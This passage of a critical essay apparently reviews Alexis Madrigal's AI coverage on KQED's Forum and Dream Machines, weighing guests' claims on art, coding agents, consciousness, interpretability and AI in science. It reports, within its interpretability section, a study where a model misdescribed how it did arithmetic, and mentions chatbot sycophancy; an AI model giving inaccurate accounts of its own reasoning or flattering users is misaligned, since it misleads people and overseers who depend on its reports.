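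He then offered a rule of thumb that AI tools were "bad to very bad at human things", such as making art, writing interesting prose or surprising people with an insight. But they were astounding at "computer things", such as finding the outliers in a huge dataset or writing a small program to connect two internet services. He found them "frighteningly good" when they had reliable documents and data to work from, though he didn't consider them oracles. This is very close to Willison's advice from three years earlier.

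As evidence, he described a membership programme he runs with his wife. He used to type each new member's number into a spreadsheet by hand. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write code that would check for new members and fill in the sheet, and it guided him through running the code on a cloud service. He and his wife had since automated half a dozen household chores the same way. He said this had changed how he thought about the tools, and compared them to Yahoo Pipes, an old service for connecting websites that had never quite worked.

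This is a good example of a useful tool, but Madrigal was not a complete beginner. He had written his own script to collect Netflix's categories twelve years earlier. The example also supports only half of his rule, since he gave no example of AI failing at a human thing. Programming itself was skilled human work until very recently. If a task becomes a "computer thing" once AI can do it, the rule can't be used to predict what AI will do next.

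Better image generators would refute Madrigal's claim about art but not Chiang's, which doesn't depend on the work being bad. In an interview published by TU Dresden, a German university, Chiang said he wouldn't react to a machine-made image as he would to Picasso's *Guernica*, because he would know the machine could produce endless images at the touch of a button.

Madrigal's three guests were technology journalists. He pointed out to one of them, Maxwell Zeff of Wired, that most big companies in a survey had seen no productivity gain from AI, yet a few months later AI companies were saying that their staff no longer wrote code and were using Claude to build the next Claude. Zeff explained that a coding agent can use the programmer's files and tools. An engineer can ask in plain English for a new menu on a website, and the agent finds where it should go and writes the code. This reduces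 an hour or two of work to a minute of typing, although engineers still review the result. Zeff added that people in journalism, finance, law and medicine had not yet seen a comparable change. That partly resolves the contradiction, since a survey of whole companies would include many people whose work had barely changed. But Zeff was relying on what engineers told him, and AI companies have an interest in describing their products as transformative.

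Madrigal also asked Heather Kelly, formerly of The Washington Post, whether she was saving time or just creating different work. Kelly felt she was saving time but tended to fill it with new projects, and she still had to check what the AI had done.

His best question was how to tell which kinds of friction, the small difficulties that slow people down, are good and necessary. Nitasha Tiku, another former Post reporter, described the ones she wanted to remove, such as having to use separate messaging apps and reformat court records. She blamed companies that keep their data closed, and welcomed anything that served users instead. Her complaint was reasonable, but she didn't say which difficulties to keep. Kelly had come closer to an answer earlier in the hour, when she mentioned how little separates getting help with an essay from cheating.

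She had also said that some people were forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Madrigal moved on to coding. He had promised to discuss the risks later in the programme, but KQED's transcript ends at the first break, before any listeners called in.

### Which risks he has covered

Madrigal's interviews cover several AI risks: the power of a few companies, false statements, voices that impersonate real people, changes to work, and the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons. Forum has covered some of these in more depth in episodes hosted by Mina Kim instead of Madrigal. KQED's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights Role of AI in War* (2026) was about Anthropic's refusal to let its systems be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. An hour-long episode, available as a KQED transcript, was about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company said could find and exploit security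 flaws faster than people could fix them.

Madrigal's programme, Forum, came closest to the most extreme fears about AI in its coverage of SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, had organised a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. There is no known interview by Madrigal about human extinction from AI or about OpenAI's brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Such interviews may exist, since Forum's archive is large and often omits the host's name. Their apparent absence is not evidence of his views on either subject.

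## What Madrigal says about AI in Dream Machines

Madrigal gives more of his own opinions about AI in Dream Machines than he does on Forum. His co-host, Robin Sloan, wrote the novels *Mr. Penumbra's 24-Hour Bookstore* and *Sourdough*, and experimented with language models well before ChatGPT. In *Dream Machines revs up*, Sloan (2026) described their method as taking the contents of their text messages into a podcast studio. The first episode came out in mid-August and three more followed. On 2 November, KQED aired an hour of excerpts as the *Dream Machines Radio Special* (2026).

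The series page for KQED's *Dream Machines* credits the Krishnan Shah Family, Dorothy Marsh and other KQED members with funding the production. No AI company is among the named donors. KQED promises "true independence from industry hype" and hosts who refuse to choose between utopia and dystopia. Sloan was proud that the result was "public conversation, not industry capture". Staying independent of a likeable guest is harder, and one of the four guests co-founded an AI company whose product the hosts admired.

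### More thrilling than Uber

The first guest was Annalee Newitz, a science journalist and novelist who moved to San Francisco in the 1990s. Newitz's novella *Automatic Noodle* is set after California wins a war of independence from the United States. Its heroes are four robots who are allowed to work but not to own property or form a union, so they get around the law to open a noodle restaurant. Madrigal makes arguments as well as asking questions in KQED's transcript, *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, where the speakers are labeled.

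Madrigal said he found the AI boom "a little more thrilling" than San Francisco's last couple of booms. The "Uber for everything" start-ups, which he had surveyed in 2019, seemed to him a sad business of exploiting labour, and easy to foresee because anyone could picture a city without taxi licences. He compared social media to an oxbow lake, a bend that a river has cut off and left behind. AI interested him more because he cares about language and consciousness, and because there was "some mystery at the center of it".

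He was less cheerful about when it was happening. He said that people in the 1990s basically thought the world was getting better, and that in 2026 people across the political spectrum did not. He mentioned survey data without naming a survey. The share of Americans who tell Gallup they are satisfied with the way things are going in their country peaked at 71 per cent in February 1999. That fits his memory of the late 1990s, though Americans were much gloomier during the recession at the start of the decade.

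Newitz described the dot-com years as silly and exuberant, with too much money and a lot of it spent on sex and drugs, but saw "a real nihilism" in the AI boom and linked it to reactionary, anti-democratic politics. Newitz's examples were the network state, a plan for online communities to found their own countries, and a wish to return to monarchy that Newitz associated with the investor Peter Thiel. These are the ideas of a few rich and prominent people and don't reveal much about the thousands of engineers who work on AI, but neither host pressed the point.

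When Sloan later asked whether this boom was different in kind, Newitz said it was the same as the others, because gold, microchips and language models had all drawn wild investment into something that nobody quite understood. The two answers are compatible if investors are behaving as they always did and only the politics has changed. Newitz put AI investment in San Francisco at about $200 billion over six years, and Madrigal thought that was "like half" of the world's total. His estimate might be about right for venture capital, but it can't be right for all spending on AI, since the largest American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone, much of it on data centres.

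Newitz also used data centres to answer people who imagine AI as a voice from nowhere. Newitz called them AI's bodies and said companies put them out of sight, usually in poorer places that bear the environmental damage. Sloan objected that a model's real landscape is language. Madrigal added only that the user meets "a bright, friendly, chirpy presence". He could have said much more, since he had made much the same complaint as Newitz in 2013, about the Valley's hidden, leaking storage tanks.

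### Fluency without a speaker

Madrigal said he used to think that nobody could get the kind of linguistic performance language models show "without a conscious thing there". The models had disproved that idea, he said, because "it just turns out actually that does work".

This follows only if the models aren't conscious, and he gave no reason to think they aren't. A machine that writes fluently is what one would expect if his old belief was false, but also if it was true and the machine had some kind of experience. Whether it does is disputed. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance at under 10 per cent for the models of the time, but thought 25 per cent or more was reasonable for the systems that might follow within a decade.

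A weaker version of Madrigal's point still holds. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text written by conscious people, so it could pick up their way of talking about thoughts and feelings whether or not it has any. Fluency used to be good evidence of a mind because nothing without a mind had ever been fluent, but now there is another explanation. Madrigal is right to find this change strange, though it doesn't settle what the models are.

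Newitz was more careful here. They were not convinced that today's models are people, but wanted the possibility taken seriously. If the models were people, the companies would be building and selling people, which Newitz called reinventing slavery. That concern doesn't arise if we treat Madrigal's remark as settled.

Newitz also suggested that models may have learned fluent language easily because it is "no big deal", and that something else, such as cooking, may make humans special. Newitz, who writes about archaeology, pointed out that civilisations with writing can be harder to understand than those without it, because kings and powerful Romans decided what went on the record and modern readers rely on their accounts of everyone else.

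That is a good argument against trusting written records, but it doesn't show that language is simple. The labs needed a large share of everything people have ever written, and vast amounts of computing, before their programs could hold a conversation. How hard something is for a machine is also not a reliable measure of how much it deserves admiration. Roboticists have known since the 1980s that adult intellectual work is often easier to automate than things a small child does without thinking, which is called Moravec's paradox.

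Sloan recalled that in *Sourdough* he had used cracking an egg with one hand as a test that robot arms couldn't pass. A company in Palo Alto now has arms that can, and he found the demonstration both delightful and disturbing. He said that for ten years people had been naming things AI couldn't do, and then it did them. Madrigal had made a similar claim on Forum six months earlier, when he counted interesting prose among the human things that AI did badly. He didn't repeat it to Newitz. The two positions are compatible, since a program may write fluently and still be dull, but not long ago fluent conversation would also have counted as a human thing.

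### Does anyone understand Windows?

Madrigal was attracted by the mystery of AI, since "even the people working on it don't totally get it". Newitz was unimpressed and pointed out that no single person understands all of Microsoft Windows, which thousands of engineers have contributed to, or all of a big video game.

The comparison fails because engineers don't write a language model's parts individually. Somebody wrote each piece of Windows for a purpose, and an engineer who wants to know what it does can read the code. The knowledge is scattered among many people, and some of it is lost, but somebody once had it. For a language model, engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody chooses what any one of those numbers is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards, much as biologists do with a cell. Sloan seemed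 to have this in mind when he called the technology as much organic as engineered.

For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. No engineer had designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, rather than the method it had used.

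The difference matters most when something fails. A programmer can often trace a crash in Windows to particular lines of code and rewrite them. A lab that dislikes how its model behaves usually has to train it further and then test whether the behaviour has changed, without being sure why. For now, Madrigal has the stronger argument, though Newitz is right that ordinary software can also surprise the people responsible for it, and work like Lindsey's may reduce the difference.

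### The bitter lesson

Madrigal then said he thinks many AI workers in San Francisco more or less believe that "humans suck at figuring stuff out", so they would rather feed every word and video into a machine and let it find the pattern of what a human is. He wondered how having so many people who think that way would affect the city. He was giving his impression and quoted nobody who held this view.

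Sloan called it "the bitter lesson", and the hosts used the term loosely. It comes from a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and saw that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helped at first and was satisfying to do, but progress then levelled off. Eventually a more general method overtook the program by using far more computing power, which kept getting cheaper.

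Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had wanted a program that understood the game as people do, and were dismayed in 1997 when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through huge numbers of positions. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, programs that learned from images replaced those that looked for edges and shapes researchers had specified. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computing. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insight mattered less than they had hoped. Chinook, the checkers program in Madrigal's 2017 article, is a fair example of search.

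Sloan called it the bitter lesson "of data", but Sutton was writing about computation. He was also giving advice on how to build AI, not discussing whether people can understand themselves. Madrigal's description has some basis, since Sutton did say that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to keep looking for simple ways to think about them. But Sutton wanted programs that could make discoveries as people do, instead of programs filled with what people had already discovered. A model trained on every podcast ever made looks more like the second kind, and in 2025 Sutton criticised language models for depending on human data.

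Newitz found the attitude nihilistic and anti-human. They argued that asking a machine what people are is a way to avoid asking people, and that it belongs to a culture that wants a central authority to decide everything. Newitz wanted freedom for trans people and public transport that worked, and thought the way to get them was by voting and protesting. Sloan found it paradoxical that a gigantic construction effort was driven partly by the exhaustion of a society that had given up and wanted a "machine God" to take over.

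Madrigal's own reporting on Flint complicates Newitz's objection. The city set aside an accurate model of where the lead pipes were, partly to satisfy residents who wanted a dig at every house. A model can be better than a council meeting at answering a factual question, such as where a pipe lies, and Newitz's objection is weak against that use. The objection is strong against using a model to answer a different kind of question, such as what residents want from their city.

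Newitz didn't want investment in AI to stop altogether. They had heard that Anthropic's products help programmers, and compared them to a calculator arriving in the nineteenth century. When Madrigal asked how they would prefer AI to develop, Newitz suggested giving some of the money to the humanities and social sciences, because companies that claim to be building humans don't consult the people who study humans.

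Newitz and Madrigal both expected AI to make time together in person more valuable. Newitz foresaw a backlash against "slop", or low-quality AI-made material, and more gatherings in bars, libraries and schools. Madrigal agreed that meeting in person now carries "a bonus", because you know you aren't dealing with a machine. He conceded that print doesn't have this advantage, because AI may have written the words. Newitz's example of the new community spaces was Local Economy in Oakland, which Madrigal has worked on, so he isn't a neutral observer.

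### AI in the laboratory

Jungwon Byun co-founded Elicit, an Oakland company that makes an AI research assistant for scientists. The transcript on the video page for her episode, KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026), does not name the speakers, so for most of the hosts' questions, it is unclear which man is speaking.

A scientist can ask Elicit a question or have it review a whole field, and it links each statement in its answer to a published paper or clinical trial. Byun said her team built the links because they needed to check the answers themselves. Hallucinations are still a problem, and they have become harder to catch. Early models invented papers, which a quick search would reveal. A newer model may link to a real paper that doesn't contain the information, and the reader has to read the whole paper to find out. One host suggested that the most dangerous hallucination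 would get the paper, author and subject right but change one digit in an important number. That would be as hard to spot as the wrong room sizes in Ted Chiang's photocopier story.

Byun said that Elicit's claims would always rest on "the ground truth". That is too strong by her own account, because the subtler hallucinations also link to real papers. Elicit's links make its claims easier to check, but someone still has to check them.

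Byun's best example was a research director at one of the largest drug companies, who manages 40 scientists and decides what they work on. The company used Elicit to map about 16,000 cancer drugs to see where many firms were already competing over well-understood biology and where there was room for something newer and riskier. Byun said such choices have no exactly right answer. Elicit also gives an initial estimate of each study's quality based on its methods and statistics, which the scientist can overrule. A trial with two patients would be absurd for a common illness but may be the only evidence available for a rare disease.

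A host then asked, half joking, which peptide he should inject, and whether Elicit had a responsibility to warn people off. (Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some people inject unapproved ones hoping to improve their health.) Byun replied that language models are prone to sycophancy, or praising whatever users think, and that Elicit tests how easily users can sway a model. This didn't really answer the host, because a program can contradict its user and still provide a well-cited guide to something dangerous.

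The hosts' toughest challenge was about the industry's promises. One of them said AI companies tell people not to worry about the data centres, the electricity or the stress on their jobs, because AI science will give everyone great things, including a cure for cancer. Asked whether she thought that would happen, Byun said she did. The hosts didn't ask whether the cures would justify the harms. Even if the cures arrive, they may not, and the people who live near a data centre or lose their jobs may not be the ones who benefit. Byun later returned to part of this, saying she worried about job losses and about power becoming "very consolidated and automated".

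She was more precise about timing, saying that to measure whether a cancer patient lives longer, "you just have to wait 10 years". AI can't shorten that wait, but it can shorten the work before and after the trial. Ten years is too long as a general rule, because patients with aggressive cancers may survive for only months, and regulators sometimes approve a drug on earlier signs such as a shrinking tumour. Her basic point is still sound, because a trial can't run faster than the disease progresses.

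One of the hosts observed that AI's great leaps had come in mathematics and code, and called the physical world "still a bit of a firewall". There was already good evidence for this. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A mathematician can check a proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world, but a drug has to be tested in patients over time. Also in 2025, Nature Medicine published a mid-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine had found with AI. The trial involved 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so it was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

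The firewall is weaker in the laboratory than in the clinic. A host imagined a million AI agents spotting gaps in the research and running experiments in a "scary, dark wet lab connected to the internet". Some of the equipment already exists, and Riddle (2026) visited Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, where robots do the slow liquid handling that gene editing and drug testing require. Byun thought self-improving science was "just a matter of time", though she expected putting the pieces together to take quite a while.

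Byun also believes that creativity is "just really powerful search", a view in line with Sutton's. In another respect, she doesn't fit Madrigal's picture of AI workers. She uses the word "elicit" both for drawing abilities out of a model and for drawing goals out of a person. Even when a model can do almost anything, somebody still has to explain what a good result would be, and she thinks drawing out those goals is among the hardest problems left.

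### Music and wealth

The other two episodes were about music and money. The musician and music analyst Camilo Landau discussed AI music as a guest on *Going Down the AI Music Slop Chute*, a title that suggests little enthusiasm for it.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, discussed who will benefit from the wealth AI creates. In a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, he argued that machines built to imitate people tend to replace them, which weakens workers' bargaining power and concentrates wealth among the machines' owners. Workers keep more bargaining power when machines help them do new things. Both kinds of machine can make a country richer, but he thinks the distribution of that wealth depends partly on which kind companies choose to build.

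In a radio interview the year before the podcast (MTPR, 2025), Brynjolfsson accepted a comparison between AI and the trade that devastated parts of the industrial Midwest. He said that trade had left a lot of people behind, and that it would be "a catastrophe" to repeat the mistake with a technology that will also create enormous wealth. Madrigal's *The Pacific Circuit* describes what the same trade did to the people who lived beside the port of Oakland.
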